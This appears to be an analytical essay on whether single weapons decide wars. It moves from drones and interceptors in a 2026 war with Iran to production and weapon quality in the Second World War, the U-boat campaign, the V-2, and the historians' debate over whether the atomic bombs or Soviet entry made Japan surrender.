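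Iran relied on precise mass. Its Shahed drones can fly up to 2,000 kilometres and cost about $35,000 each, so 4,400 would cost around $154 million. In the first 16 days, the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriot interceptors, nearly three times the 600 or so that the manufacturer had made in 2025. At Boot's price of $3.4 million each, those interceptors cost about $5.8 billion. The comparison exaggerates Iran's advantage, since crews also used Patriots against its more expensive ballistic missiles. But the exchange was still unfavourable to the United States, which had entered the war without cheap defences against drones.

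How much each side achieved depends partly on whose aims we judge it by. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) says that Israel wanted to eliminate Iran's nuclear programme and destroy Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. The United States focused on Iran's military power and support for allied armed groups, though its aims shifted during the war.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, gave the favourable account to the Senate in May. The War Department's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships in Region* reports him saying that his forces had met their military objectives in under 40 days and destroyed 90% of Iran's defence industry. He expected the Iranian navy to need five to ten years before it could begin to rebuild, and said that Iran had stopped supplying Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. Cooper was judging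 his own command, so his claims need independent support. The fall in Iran's drone launches gives some support, at least to the claim about its striking power.

Scharre thinks the United States failed to achieve its objectives despite being far more powerful. Iran's government survived and kept control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes. Boot likewise distinguishes tactical success from strategic results, and points out that the campaign did not secure Iran's enriched uranium.

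Cooper and Scharre could both be right, because Cooper was describing damage to Iran's forces and Scharre was describing the outcome of the war. Later events support Scharre's view. The New Indian Express' *The war that has not been won by anyone* reports that in November international inspectors still could not return to most of the bombed nuclear sites, and the fate of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium remained uncertain. The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* reports that attacks on ships in the strait reached a record in October, although the US military had earlier restored oil shipments to pre-war highs. American aircraft were still striking Iranian launch sites, so Iran had not lost its ability to attack its neighbours.

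Cheap drones did not win the war for Iran. They didn't protect its leaders, its navy or its arms factories, so they were not sufficient even to defend the country. Shuker and Milburn attribute Iran's survival and bargaining power to a strategy it had prepared for 20 years. Its decentralised command system, which it called mosaic defence, was meant to let local commanders keep fighting after their superiors died. Iran also planned to put economic pressure on its enemies by striking the Gulf states and threatening shipping. It could have used mines and missiles against tankers even without drones, so drones may not have been necessary either, although they made the pressure cheaper and easier to sustain.

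Shuker and Milburn go too far when they write that Iran was dictating the terms of peace by July, given the damage it had suffered and the continuing American pressure on its economy. But a government that mainly aims to survive can succeed while losing nearly every exchange of fire.

The Iran war provides little evidence about Biddle's theory, which does not cover bombing meant to force a government to give in. It is better evidence against the single-weapon claim. The United States and Israel had overwhelming air superiority and very accurate weapons, but these were not enough to secure the political results they wanted. Iran's leaders may have resisted longer than Yugoslavia's did in 1999 because they thought their own rule was at stake. The United States also had no ally positioned to take Tehran the way the Northern Alliance took Kabul.

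## Was the Second World War won by production or by better weapons?

In the war with Iran, the United States and its partners used up Patriot interceptors far faster than the manufacturer had been making them. The great powers of the Second World War lost weapons on a vast scale for years, so their factories mattered far more. The simplest explanation for the Allied victory is that the Allies had larger economies.

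The economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compares the two sides by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. He assigns the great powers to the sides they were on in 1942, with adjustments for France and Italy. The ratio of Allied to Axis GDP fell from 2.4 in 1938 to 2.3 in 1939, 2.1 in 1940 and 2.0 in 1941, then rose to 2.1 in 1942, 2.3 in 1943, 3.1 in 1944 and 5.0 in 1945. Much of the rise came from the United States, whose economy nearly doubled between 1938 and 1944.

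The gap in weapons was wider still. Adding up Harrison's national figures gives these totals:

| Year | Allied combat aircraft | Axis combat aircraft | Allied tanks and self-propelled guns | German and Japanese tanks and self-propelled guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 64,300 | 20,700 | 60,000 | 7,400 |
| 1943 | 105,200 | 34,700 | 70,100 | 11,500 |
| 1944 | 130,000 | 55,100 | 54,100 | 18,700 |

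Italy built only about 3,000 tanks during the war. The Allies built roughly 7 million gross tons of merchant shipping in 1942 and 14 million in 1943, mostly in American yards. Japan, the Axis power that most needed merchant ships, built less than 2 million in its best year.

### Why the ratio does not explain 1940 to 1942

Germany conquered most of Europe in 1940 and 1941, even though the Allies had a two-to-one advantage by Harrison's ratio. The ratio is that high partly because it includes the United States and the Soviet Union before either was fighting Germany. An unsigned 2003 article on the website OnWar recalculates it from his figures, using the previous year's GDP and only the great powers at war. Britain and France began with 1.25 times Germany's GDP. After France's defeat in June 1940, Britain had 0.51 times the GDP of Germany and Italy, or 0.38 times if French output counts for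 the Axis. The German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 brought the ratio back to about 1, and American entry that December raised it to 1.83.

These figures make Britain look weaker than it was, because they leave out its empire and its trade. In Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), the historian David Edgerton cites a wartime estimate by the economist Geoffrey Crowther that Britain and its dominions had an income of 40 units against 55 for all of Nazi Europe, a ratio of about 0.7. Britain was also richer per head, so it could spare more for weapons after feeding its people, and it imported much of its food instead of keeping workers on farms. In 1940 it built 8,600 combat aircraft, while Germany built 6,600.

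A large economy also takes time to convert to war production. In 1941 the American economy was more than two and a half times the size of Germany's, but the United States spent 11% of its national income on war and Germany 52%. Multiplying those shares by GDP gives a rough estimate of war spending, about $120 billion for the United States and $214 billion for Germany in 1990 prices. The same calculation for 1943 gives $588 billion and $298 billion.

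A larger economy is an advantage only if a country's armies or geography keep it in the war long enough to use it. Germany beat France in six weeks in 1940 because the French army lost on the battlefield, and Edgerton rejects the idea that industrial weakness caused the Allied defeat. Harrison likewise thinks that surprise, speed and skill mattered more than economics until about 1942.

### Turning output into fighting power

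The Soviet Union is a difficult case for anyone who explains the war by GDP. By 1942 the German invasion had cut its economy to about two-thirds the size of Germany's. Yet it built 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns that year to Germany's 6,200, and almost twice as many combat aircraft. Both countries put a little over 60% of their output into the war, so the share of output can't explain the difference.

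The explanation lies partly in what each country chose to make, since Germany was also building 244 submarines that year, and partly in how they made it. Harrison describes Soviet and American factories turning out a few standard models on conveyor belts, while German industry relied on small firms and skilled craftsmen who kept improving the product. Germany began to change this only in 1942 and 1943. The Soviet Union also received American and British supplies.

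The British historian Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995) is about this conversion of resources into fighting power. According to Publishers Weekly's *Why the Allies Won*, he argued that the Allies built technology and logistics into one comprehensive war effort and greatly improved armed forces that had started out inferior. *With such overwhelming numbers, how could the Allies not win?*, a War Room essay by the military historian Heather Venable, adds that he gave much of the credit to administration. Germany and Japan promoted fighting men and neglected organisation, and he doubted that either would have given supreme command to someone like Eisenhower, who had no combat experience. Overy thought ordinary aircraft, tanks and trucks mattered more than Germany's rockets and jets.

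Overy also stressed how narrowly the Allies won some battles. He wrote that ten bombs in ten minutes settled the result at Midway in June 1942. That doesn't show the war itself was close, because the United States could have lost at Midway and still outbuilt Japan. In 1943 it completed 2,654 major naval vessels to Japan's 122. Overy's point about narrow margins applies better to the Soviet Union in 1941, where a defeat could have removed a whole economy from the Allied side. Venable also notes that Overy says the Allies learned quickly but doesn't explain in detail how.

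### Destroying weapons before they reached the front

Phillips O'Brien, a historian at the University of St Andrews, argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) and in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's collection that the Axis lost most of its potential strength far from any land battle.

O'Brien starts from what the great powers built. Aircraft and ships, with their weapons, made up 83% of Japan's arms output in 1944 and 74% of America's in late 1943, according to *World War II*, Harrison's (2015) review of his book. The share was about 65% in Britain and Germany, and only 33% in the Soviet Union. Tanks usually made up less than a tenth of German output.

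O'Brien describes three stages at which Allied air and sea power destroyed Axis weapons. First, it kept materials from reaching factories. Japan controlled plenty of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, in the Dutch East Indies, but by 1944 it could not ship enough home. Second, bombers hit the factories themselves, which worked less well than air commanders had hoped. Third, weapons were lost on the way to the front. Fuel shortages cut pilot training, and hurriedly built aircraft had undiscovered faults, so at times Japan lost up to twice as many aircraft outside combat as in it.

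The land battles destroyed less equipment than their reputation suggests. O'Brien puts German armour losses at Kursk, the huge tank battle of July 1943, at 0.2% of annual output. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* gives about 350 armoured vehicles lost in the ten most intense days, nearly 3% of the more than 12,000 built that year. The two figures agree if O'Brien means a share of all German munitions, of which armoured vehicles were about 7%. By either measure, German factories could replace the losses within weeks.

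Harrison, who had long held that the Eastern Front decided the war, accepts much of this but thinks O'Brien goes too far. Germany lost 2,000 tanks and 800,000 men at Stalingrad, and the men were harder to replace. Ships and aircraft also needed territory for their bases and factories, and infantry had to take it. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, Germany could have turned all its strength against Britain and the United States. In Harrison's view, ships, planes and infantry were partial substitutes that each country combined according to its needs, so no single theatre was decisive.

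This criticism is convincing, because a country's spending shows what its leaders thought important, which may not be what defeated its enemy. O'Brien's best evidence is that in the summer of 1943 Germany concentrated its fighters at home against Allied bombers, which left its armies in the east with little air cover. The Soviet advance therefore depended partly on a campaign in which the Soviet Union took almost no part.

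### Mass and the quality of German soldiers

John Ellis argued in *Brute Force* (1990), according to Kirkus Reviews' *Brute Force*, that the Allies won through overwhelming quantities of equipment, which their generals used badly. For example, he thought they could have removed up to 40 German divisions from the war by closing the Falaise Gap in Normandy, through which many German troops escaped in August 1944. He also thought, contrary to O'Brien, that bombing achieved little until well after D-Day. O'Brien has the better argument, because the bombers drew German fighters away from the front even when they missed their targets. The Cove's *Brute Force*, an Australian Army reading guide, criticises Ellis for relying on the flawed American bombing survey made after the war.

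If German units fought better man for man, that would support Ellis. Trevor Dupuy, whose statistical work on combat the first section introduced, claimed in 1978 that they did. In a passage quoted in Adam Tooze's *For the anniversary of D-Day*, Dupuy wrote that German ground soldiers inflicted casualties at a rate about 50% higher than they suffered from British and American troops "under all circumstances", meaning whether they were attacking or defending, and whether they won or lost.

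Dupuy collected records of individual engagements and compared the casualties each side caused relative to its size. A dug-in defender normally inflicts more casualties than an attacker, so he adjusted the figures for posture, terrain and other conditions. Critics, including the American soldier and historian John Sloan Brown, objected that the sample contained too many of Germany's better divisions and that the result depended heavily on the adjustments. Dupuy defended his figures. Germany was mostly on the defensive in the engagements he studied, so a modest error in the adjustment for defending could create or remove much of the German advantage.

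Some of the German advantage in "fighting power" may have come from weapons, although the soldiers also had to know how to use them. Tooze notes that a German infantry company had as many as 15 light machine guns, while an American one had 2.

Even if Dupuy was right, an advantage of this size was not enough. In Lanchester's equations, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so a force whose soldiers are 50% more effective loses to an otherwise equal force that is more than about 22% larger. Harrison puts the Allied advantage in total armed forces in 1944 at 1.9 to 1 on the eastern front, and at the same ratio on the western and Pacific fronts combined. The equations are too crude to predict a real battle, but they show why a better army could keep winning engagements and still lose the war. Harrison believes that Germany and Japan could still have won if the quantities had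 been equal, so Allied material superiority was probably necessary for victory.

But "brute force" leaves out how well the Allies coordinated their firepower. Tooze describes how artillery observers, spotter planes and radio networks let British and American gunners concentrate shells on a target within minutes. In August 1944 German troops surrounded American infantry on a hill near Mortain, in Normandy. By the second day the infantry had almost no ammunition. Lieutenant Robert Weiss, an artillery observer with a failing radio, called in 193 fire missions over six days, and the infantry held the hill. They depended on American factories for the shells, and on radios, trained observers and gun crews to land them in the right place.

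### The Battle of the Atlantic

American weapons and troops could reach Europe only by sea, and Germany tried to stop them with submarines, known as U-boats. Their commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, hoped to sink ships faster than the Allies could build them. Edgerton thinks historians exaggerate how close Britain came to a siege. Britain replaced bulky imports with compact ones, for example by shipping meat instead of animal feed, and in 1943 and 1944 its imports were worth more in real terms than before the war. But every ship sunk reduced what the Allies could send overseas.

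Wartime U-boats spent most of their time on the surface because under water they were slower than most convoys and soon ran down their batteries. Dönitz spread them in a long line across the route he expected a convoy to take. The first boat to sight the convoy followed it and reported by radio, headquarters called in the others, and the group attacked together at night. They attacked on the surface because asdic, the British sonar, was poor at finding surfaced boats.

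The main Allied countermeasures each disrupted a different part of this method:

- **Codebreaking** told the Admiralty where the lines were, so convoys could sail around them.
- **Direction finding** picked up the shadowing U-boat's radio report and gave its bearing, so an escort ship could force it to dive and lose contact.
- **Long-range aircraft** forced the other U-boats under water as they gathered, where they were too slow to catch up. Until spring 1943 the middle of the Atlantic lay beyond the reach of nearly all land-based aircraft. A few dozen Liberator bombers with extra fuel, helped by small aircraft carriers, closed this gap.
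- **Radar** with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres found surfaced U-boats at night and in fog, and German warning receivers couldn't detect it.
- **Escort groups** trained and sailed together, and extra support groups could reinforce a threatened convoy and stay behind to hunt.
- **Shipbuilding** replaced the ships that got through none of this safely.

In March 1943 the U-boats sank more than 20 ships from two neighbouring convoys and lost one of their own. Early in May, some 40 of them gathered against the slow westbound convoy ONS 5. They sank about a dozen ships, but then fog came down, and the escorts could see the U-boats on radar while the U-boats could hardly see anything. Together with aircraft, the escorts sank at least six of them. Germany lost about 40 U-boats that month and was building an average of 22 or 23 a month. On 24 May Dönitz withdrew his forces from the main North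 Atlantic convoy routes.

According to War Room, Overy attributed the sudden change to months of patient work while tactics and technology improved, and rejected the idea that one invention caused it. Imagining the campaign without each element in turn supports his view, although some elements mattered more than others.

Codebreaking was probably not necessary to the Allied victory over the U-boats in May 1943. After the Germans adopted a more complex cipher machine, the Allies could not read the Atlantic U-boats' messages for most of 1942, yet they survived. Their losses that year were terrible, but partly because U-boats found ships sailing without escorts off the American coast. By May 1943, so many U-boats were at sea that convoys often could not avoid them and had to fight.

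The case that radar and aircraft were necessary in May is stronger. Without radar, the fog around ONS 5 would have hidden the U-boats as well as the convoy, and without aircraft, U-boat groups could have gathered undisturbed in mid-ocean. But neither was enough by itself, because a Liberator could not stay with a convoy for a whole crossing, and a radar contact was of little use unless a trained crew could reach the U-boat and sink it. Direction finding could partly make up for missing radar, and support groups could partly make up for missing aircraft, so losing any one of these would more likely have delayed the victory than prevented it.

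By 1943 the Allies were building so many ships that the U-boats probably could not have cut the Atlantic route, even if they had not been defeated in May. In 1942 the Allies lost nearly 8 million gross tons of shipping, slightly more than they built. In the worst months they lost about 800,000 tons. If they had lost that much in every month of 1943, they would have lost 9.6 million tons and still built 14 million. But new ships did not replace drowned sailors or lost cargoes, and the Allies could hardly have built up an invasion army in Britain so quickly while taking such losses. Production made the Allies hard to defeat at sea, and escorts, aircraft and sensors together let them use the ocean with acceptable losses.

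### The V-2

As Germany fell behind in quantity, its leaders increasingly hoped that new weapons would save them. The V-2, which German forces first fired in September 1944, was the first long-range ballistic missile. It reached its target faster than sound, so people on the ground had no warning, and no defence could stop it in flight. This made it a promising candidate for a weapon that could win a war through technical superiority alone.

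The V-2 programme cost an estimated half a billion wartime dollars, around a quarter of what the United States spent on the atomic bomb. Germany's economy was less than a third the size of America's, so the burden was comparable. Germany launched about 3,000 V-2s, mostly at London and the Belgian port of Antwerp, and they killed between 5,000 and 9,000 people, or two or three per rocket. At least 10,000 concentration camp prisoners died from the forced labour used to build the rockets.

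Each V-2 carried about a ton of explosive, so the whole campaign delivered around 3,000 tons. Tooze points out that Allied bombers could drop more than that in a single attack, within minutes. The rocket was too inaccurate to hit a particular factory, bridge or dock, except by luck. Antwerp remained a major Allied supply port throughout the bombardment. *No, AI will not win the next war*, an opinion article in The Hill by two American air force officers, notes that V-1 flying bombs and V-2s together caused far fewer civilian casualties in Britain than ordinary bombing had.

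Germany got little from the V-weapons compared with what it spent on them, although they had real advantages. The V-2 needed no pilot or aviation fuel, both of which Germany was running out of, and the Allies diverted bombers to attack the V-weapon sites. After the war, American investigators estimated that the V-weapons had used as much industrial effort as about 24,000 fighter aircraft. On paper, that would have been a huge addition to the 34,100 combat aircraft of all kinds that Germany built in 1944.

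It probably would not have saved Germany either. By 1944 the Luftwaffe was sending barely trained pilots into combat because it lacked the fuel to train them, and it was losing as many aircraft on the way to the front as in battle. Many of the extra fighters would have sat on the ground or crashed. Spending the money on fuel production and pilot training in 1942 would have done more good, but Germany would still have faced three larger or comparable economies at once.

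## Did the atomic bomb alone make Japan surrender?

The atomic bomb is the strongest candidate for a weapon that won a war almost by itself. Trevor Dupuy allowed nuclear weapons as the one possible exception to his view of technology in war, and that exception rests on Japan. On 6 August 1945 one American aircraft destroyed most of Hiroshima with one atomic bomb. Three days later another bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki. On 15 August, before any Allied army had landed on Japan's main islands, Emperor Hirohito told his people that the war was over.

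The Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two atomic bombings, and by then Japan had lost its navy, its trade and most of its large cities. Historians have to work out which of these events made Japan's leaders surrender.

### Japan in July 1945

Japan was defeated well before it surrendered. As the historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa told Stars and Stripes, "True defeat and surrender are two different things." By the summer of 1945 most of Japan's navy had been sunk and its armies were scattered across what was left of its empire, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision*. An Allied blockade had cut it off from outside resources, as Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* notes. Since March, American bombers had burned more than 177 square miles (about 460 square kilometres) of Japanese cities and left over 8 million people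 homeless. Wilson (2007), in *The Winning Weapon?*, adds that American planners were running out of cities and had begun to target towns of 30,000 people.

Six men effectively governed Japan as the Supreme War Council. They were the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki; the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo; the army and navy ministers, Korechika Anami and Mitsumasa Yonai; and the army and navy chiefs of staff, Yoshijiro Umezu and Soemu Toyoda. All six wanted to end the war on better terms than unconditional surrender, and they had two ideas for getting them.

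Togo's group hoped that the Soviet Union, whose neutrality pact with Japan ran until April 1946, would mediate. The Japanese did not know that Stalin had already promised his allies to attack Japan. Anami and the chiefs of staff preferred to fight one great battle when the Americans landed, probably on the southern island of Kyushu, and hoped to kill so many of them that the United States would offer a compromise. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) reports that the Americans were preparing to land in about November 1945 and again in March 1946, and that no Japanese unit had surrendered at any point in the war.

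On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Proclamation, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction". Stalin had not signed it, so the Japanese government put off its answer and waited to hear from Moscow. Its ambassador there, Naotake Sato, thought waiting was hopeless. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) summarises a cable, intercepted by American codebreakers, in which he warned that if the government kept delaying, "all Japan will be reduced to ashes".

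### From Hiroshima to the broadcast

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed at least 70,000 people immediately and many more later. Reports of an attack reached Tokyo the same day. On 7 August the government learned that President Truman had said the bomb was atomic. The cabinet met that afternoon, but the army said it could not be sure what the weapon was, so the ministers sent investigators to Hiroshima and decided to protest through the Red Cross. Togo then cabled Sato, telling him to get an answer from the Soviet government at once.

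On 8 August Togo saw the Emperor, who told him to end the war as soon as possible. Togo and Suzuki agreed that the Supreme War Council should meet the next day. In Moscow that evening, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, finally met Sato. Sato expected a reply about mediation, but Molotov gave him a declaration of war.

Early on 9 August, about 1.5 million Soviet troops attacked Japanese-controlled Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The Japanese government learned of the attack from a news agency at about 4 a.m., and the council met at 10:30. During the meeting, its members learned that a second atomic bomb had hit Nagasaki, where it killed at least 39,000 people immediately.

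The council split three to three. Suzuki, Togo and Yonai would accept the Potsdam terms on one condition, that Japan could keep its imperial house. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda also insisted that there be no occupation, and that Japan disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. The cabinet, which could act only unanimously, could not agree either. Late that night both sides argued their cases before the Emperor in the palace bomb shelter, and he chose to accept the terms with the single condition.

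Japan sent its offer on 10 August. Truman barred further atomic attacks without his personal approval, but his government did not accept the condition as written. Its reply placed the Emperor's authority under an Allied commander and left the future of the throne unclear. Umezu and Toyoda urged the Emperor to refuse. On 13 August the cabinet split again.

The Emperor intervened a second time on the morning of 14 August and told his ministers to accept the American reply. In Washington, Truman was weighing a third atomic attack only hours before he received news of Japan's acceptance, according to a British telegram, *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (National Security Archive, 2017). That night army officers tried and failed to seize the palace and find the recording of the Emperor's announcement. Anami killed himself early on 15 August. The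 recording, in which the Emperor did not use the word "surrender", was broadcast later that day.

### The argument for the bomb

Sadao Asada's "The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender" (1998) and Richard Frank's *Downfall* (1999) give the bomb the leading role in Japan's surrender. Hasegawa's *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* (2007) sets out their evidence and disputes it.

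The argument that the bomb was decisive relies heavily on events before the Soviet attack. Togo recalled that on 8 August the Emperor told him the new weapon made it less and less possible to go on fighting. Hisatsune Sakomizu, Prime Minister Suzuki's cabinet secretary, recalled that on the same night Suzuki said he would speak in favor of ending the war at the next day's council. If both memories are accurate, the Emperor and the prime minister had decided to end the war before they knew that the Soviet Union had entered it.

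Suzuki also explained how one bomb could have changed the leaders' minds when months of bombing had not. He told American interrogators in December 1945 that the council had planned to defeat a landing, but that after the atomic bomb it believed the United States would no longer need to land. The plan for a great battle depended on the enemy coming ashore. If the United States could destroy Japan from the air, it would never have to expose its soldiers to the Japanese army, which would then have nothing left to bargain with.

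Frank calls Soviet entry "significant but not decisive". He argues that the Japanese army had already written off Manchuria, and that the Soviet navy had few landing craft for reaching Japan itself. He told The Moscow Times (2010) that he still disagreed with Hasegawa about which event mattered more. But they agreed that Japan's government and the Emperor bore the ultimate responsibility for what had happened.

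### The argument for Soviet entry

Hasegawa made the opposing case in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) and in his later essay. He argues that the Hiroshima bomb made Japan's leaders more anxious to end the war but did not change how they hoped to end it, which was through Soviet mediation. Soviet entry into the war ended that hope and forced them, for the first time, to decide whether to accept the Potsdam terms.

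Soviet entry into the war also damaged Japan's military plan. The army had moved troops south to meet the Americans. Its defence of the northern island of Hokkaido depended on 114,000 men spread between three areas far apart, none of which covered the place where Soviet forces intended to land. Frank himself thought a Soviet landing there would probably have succeeded, although he doubted that this worried Tokyo much at the time. In June the council had agreed that Soviet entry would "determine the fate of the Empire".

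Hasegawa's best evidence of motive is a remark by Suzuki on 13 August, when Anami asked for more time. Suzuki refused because delay would let the Soviet Union take Hokkaido as well as Manchuria and Korea. "We must end the war when we can deal with the United States," he said. The men around the Emperor feared that a communist power would abolish the throne if it shared in the occupation. Hasegawa does not think Soviet entry was enough either. In his account, the immediate cause was the Emperor's decision, which a small group of officials and courtiers arranged.

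Hasegawa's argument changed the mind of Richard Rhodes, who wrote a well-known history of the bomb. Rhodes told Cook, in *Why Japan Surrendered*, that the two bombings had not driven Japan's decision to surrender.

Wilson goes further and asks whether the bomb had any effect. American bombers attacked 25 cities in the three weeks before Hiroshima, and by his count eight of them suffered greater damage than Hiroshima did, though none had as many casualties. He asks why the destruction of one more city would have moved Japan's leaders if the destruction of 66 others that summer had not. Only two documented remarks by members of the council mention the bombing campaign.

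Wilson also argues that the Hiroshima bomb, equivalent to 16,000 tons of TNT, was only three or four times as powerful as a typical raid by 500 bombers. But he miscalculates the raid's tonnage. At the 8,000 to 10,000 pounds he gives for each B-29, 500 of them would carry 2,000 to 2,500 tons, half his total. The atomic bomb was therefore six to eight times as powerful as the raid.

Yet his broader point survives, because one huge explosion wastes much of its energy at the centre. The area that a blast flattens grows roughly as

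area = k × W^(2/3),

where W is the explosive power in tons and k is the area that a one-ton bomb flattens. For W = 16,000 this gives about 635k, as much as 635 separate one-ton bombs, if they don't overlap. A raid with 2,000 tons of bombs could in principle flatten more. The calculation leaves out fire, which did most of the damage in ordinary raids and a great deal at Hiroshima, and it leaves out radiation. But it shows that the bomb's physical novelty lay less in how much it destroyed than in the fact that one aircraft could do it.

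Wilson's comparison does not refute Suzuki's argument, though. Leaders who had lost 66 cities might still have been shocked to learn that the enemy could now destroy a city with a single aircraft, if they believed the enemy could keep doing so.

### Military weakness and fear of revolt

Other scholars think the bomb and the Soviet attack are not enough to explain the surrender. Robert Pape, in "Why Japan Surrendered" (1993), argued that Japan gave in because its armed forces could no longer defend the home islands. In his view, the blockade had starved Japan's industry and army of supplies, the Soviet attack removed any remaining hope, and civilian suffering from firebombing and atomic bombs made little difference.

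Pape's emphasis on the blockade is a useful correction, since the blockade had been weakening Japan for months before August. His theory explains the timing of the surrender less well. According to Sullivan, in *Mechanism for Strategic Coercion*, Pape assumes that states make decisions as if they were rational, unitary actors. The Japanese government was not unitary in August 1945. Three of the council's six members wanted to hold out for better terms, while the other three, facing the same military position, did not.

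Some of those who wanted peace were also afraid of their own people. Yonai told a colleague on 12 August that his main reason for wanting to end the war was the domestic situation, and that the atomic bombs and Soviet entry were "gifts from the gods" because they let the government stop fighting without admitting this. *The Specter of Revolution*, a thesis on the domestic sources of the surrender, criticises historians for concentrating on the military situation. Yonai's remark is good evidence that domestic fears mattered too, because he made it privately at the time. He already wanted to surrender, so the bomb mattered to him as an excuse that the army could accept.

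Barton Bernstein, another American historian, gives the bomb considerable weight but thinks that Soviet entry into the war, on top of conventional bombing and blockade, would probably have brought about surrender without it.

### What the evidence can bear

Wilson regards the timing of the council's meeting as some of his best evidence. He points out that the council did not meet for about three days after Hiroshima but met within about six hours of the news from Manchuria. He contrasts the delay after Hiroshima with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy's advisers assembled less than three hours after he heard about the Soviet missiles.

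The contrast is weaker than it looks, because Togo and Suzuki had already agreed on 8 August that the council should meet the next day. Sakomizu had tried to arrange the meeting sooner, but some of the military members had other engagements. Hasegawa replies that the meeting on 9 August needed a new summons, and that its speed still shows urgency. That may be so, but the council would probably have met that morning anyway. The government also had some reason to wait, because Suzuki did not receive a physicist's report on what had destroyed Hiroshima until the evening of 8 August.

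Still, generals who believed the war had completely changed would presumably have cancelled their engagements. The delay is fair evidence that Hiroshima did not cause panic, but it doesn't show that the bombing had no effect. Wilson claims that the Emperor did nothing after the bombing except ask for more details, which conflicts with Togo's account of their conversation on 8 August.

The Emperor's public statements settle even less. His announcement of 15 August mentions the enemy's "new and most cruel bomb" but does not specifically mention the Soviet attack. Frank treats this as important, but on 17 August the Emperor issued a separate message to his soldiers and sailors that gives Soviet entry into the war as a reason to stop fighting and leaves out the bomb. Each message was meant to persuade its audience, so neither is good evidence of what had persuaded the Emperor himself. Civilians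 had lived through months of bombing, while an officer in China might not have seen civilian deaths as a reason to surrender.

Postwar testimony is also unreliable. Many witnesses feared prosecution or wanted to protect the Emperor, and the generals needed an explanation for losing. Sakomizu admitted that the idea was to blame the defeat on the atomic bomb alone and not on the military, and called this "a clever pretext". Koichi Kido, the Emperor's closest adviser, said once that the bomb alone could have ended the war, and another time that both the bomb and Soviet entry had been crucial.

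The case for Soviet entry also relies on postwar testimony. Hasegawa quotes Admiral Toyoda, who said after the war that Soviet entry did more than the bombs to hasten the surrender. He also quotes General Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, who called Soviet entry a great shock. But in the same interview Kawabe said he couldn't say definitively which mattered more because the two blows had come so close together. Hasegawa argues that statements like Toyoda's deserve extra weight because American interrogators would have preferred to hear about the bomb. This argument is reasonable, but the statements are still memories from years later rather than records from 1945.

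Documents from before 9 August are much better evidence. The most useful is Togo's cable to Sato on 7 August, which shows that the foreign minister was still pursuing Soviet mediation a day after Hiroshima, even after the cabinet had discussed the bombing. Asada reads the Emperor's words on 8 August about "bargaining" for better terms as a reference to the Allies, but Japan was then trying to bargain only with the Soviet government. Kawabe's diary is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On 7 August he wrote that the bomb had seriously disturbed him and that Japan must fight on. On 9 August he admitted that he had misjudged the Soviet Union, and proposed martial law and a military dictatorship. He still wanted to fight on, so Soviet entry did not make him accept surrender either.

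Hasegawa's account therefore fits the documents better than Frank's or Asada's on when Japan abandoned its existing policy. Suzuki's explanation of why the bomb mattered is plausible, and he may have believed it. But he attributed that reasoning to the whole council, and even after Nagasaki Anami kept insisting that the army could inflict huge losses on an American landing. The bomb seems to have made the Emperor, Togo and Suzuki more determined to end the war, without persuading the men who were blocking them.

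### Would Japan have surrendered without it?

In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of what bombing had achieved, concluded that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry or an invasion. Many later critics of the bombing relied on this conclusion.

Bernstein showed that the US Strategic Bombing Survey's own interviews did not support its conclusion that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry or a planned invasion. Hasegawa agrees, and says the Survey's evidence mostly points to the importance of the bombs and of Soviet entry. The investigators were also studying air power, and their conclusion implied that ordinary bombing had very nearly won the war. Japan's conduct before the first atomic bomb fell on 6 August is further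 evidence against that conclusion. After five months of fire raids, its leaders were still trying to get the Soviet Union to mediate.

A more plausible alternative is that the Soviet Union entered the war but the United States dropped no atomic bombs. Bernstein thinks it "far more likely than not" that Japan would then have surrendered before November, and Hasegawa is more confident. Asada thinks Japan might have held out past November, but he concedes that Soviet entry left it strategically bankrupt.

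The hardest thing to judge is what the bombs would have done if the Soviet Union had stayed neutral. Hasegawa thinks Japan would have gone on waiting for Moscow after two bombs, and perhaps after a third and a fourth. He admits he can't say whether it could have withstood all seven that the United States expected to produce before 1 November, and nobody else can either. The Japanese navy's chief of staff believed the Americans would not be able to drop such bombs often. Anami told his colleagues that the Americans might have more than a hundred, but he did not change his position.

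### What it took to drop two bombs

Anami's figure was far too high. After Nagasaki the United States had no bomb ready, and the next would have been ready some time after 17 August. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, expected to have more than ten by the end of November. Ordinary bombers had attacked 25 cities in three weeks, so for the rest of 1945 atomic bombs would have added little to what the United States could already destroy.

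American commanders did not assume that the bomb had won the war. On 12 August army intelligence predicted that if Japan kept fighting, atomic bombs would not have a decisive effect in the next 30 days. The next day General John Hull, a senior war planner, asked one of Groves's colleagues whether they should save the next bombs for targets that would directly support the invasion.

Even these few bombs took an enormous effort. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, most of them building and running plants that produced tiny amounts of uranium and plutonium. The B-29 programme cost more, around $3 billion. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 9,000 pounds and the Nagasaki bomb about 10,000, and the B-29 was the aircraft that could carry such weights from American island bases to Japan and return.

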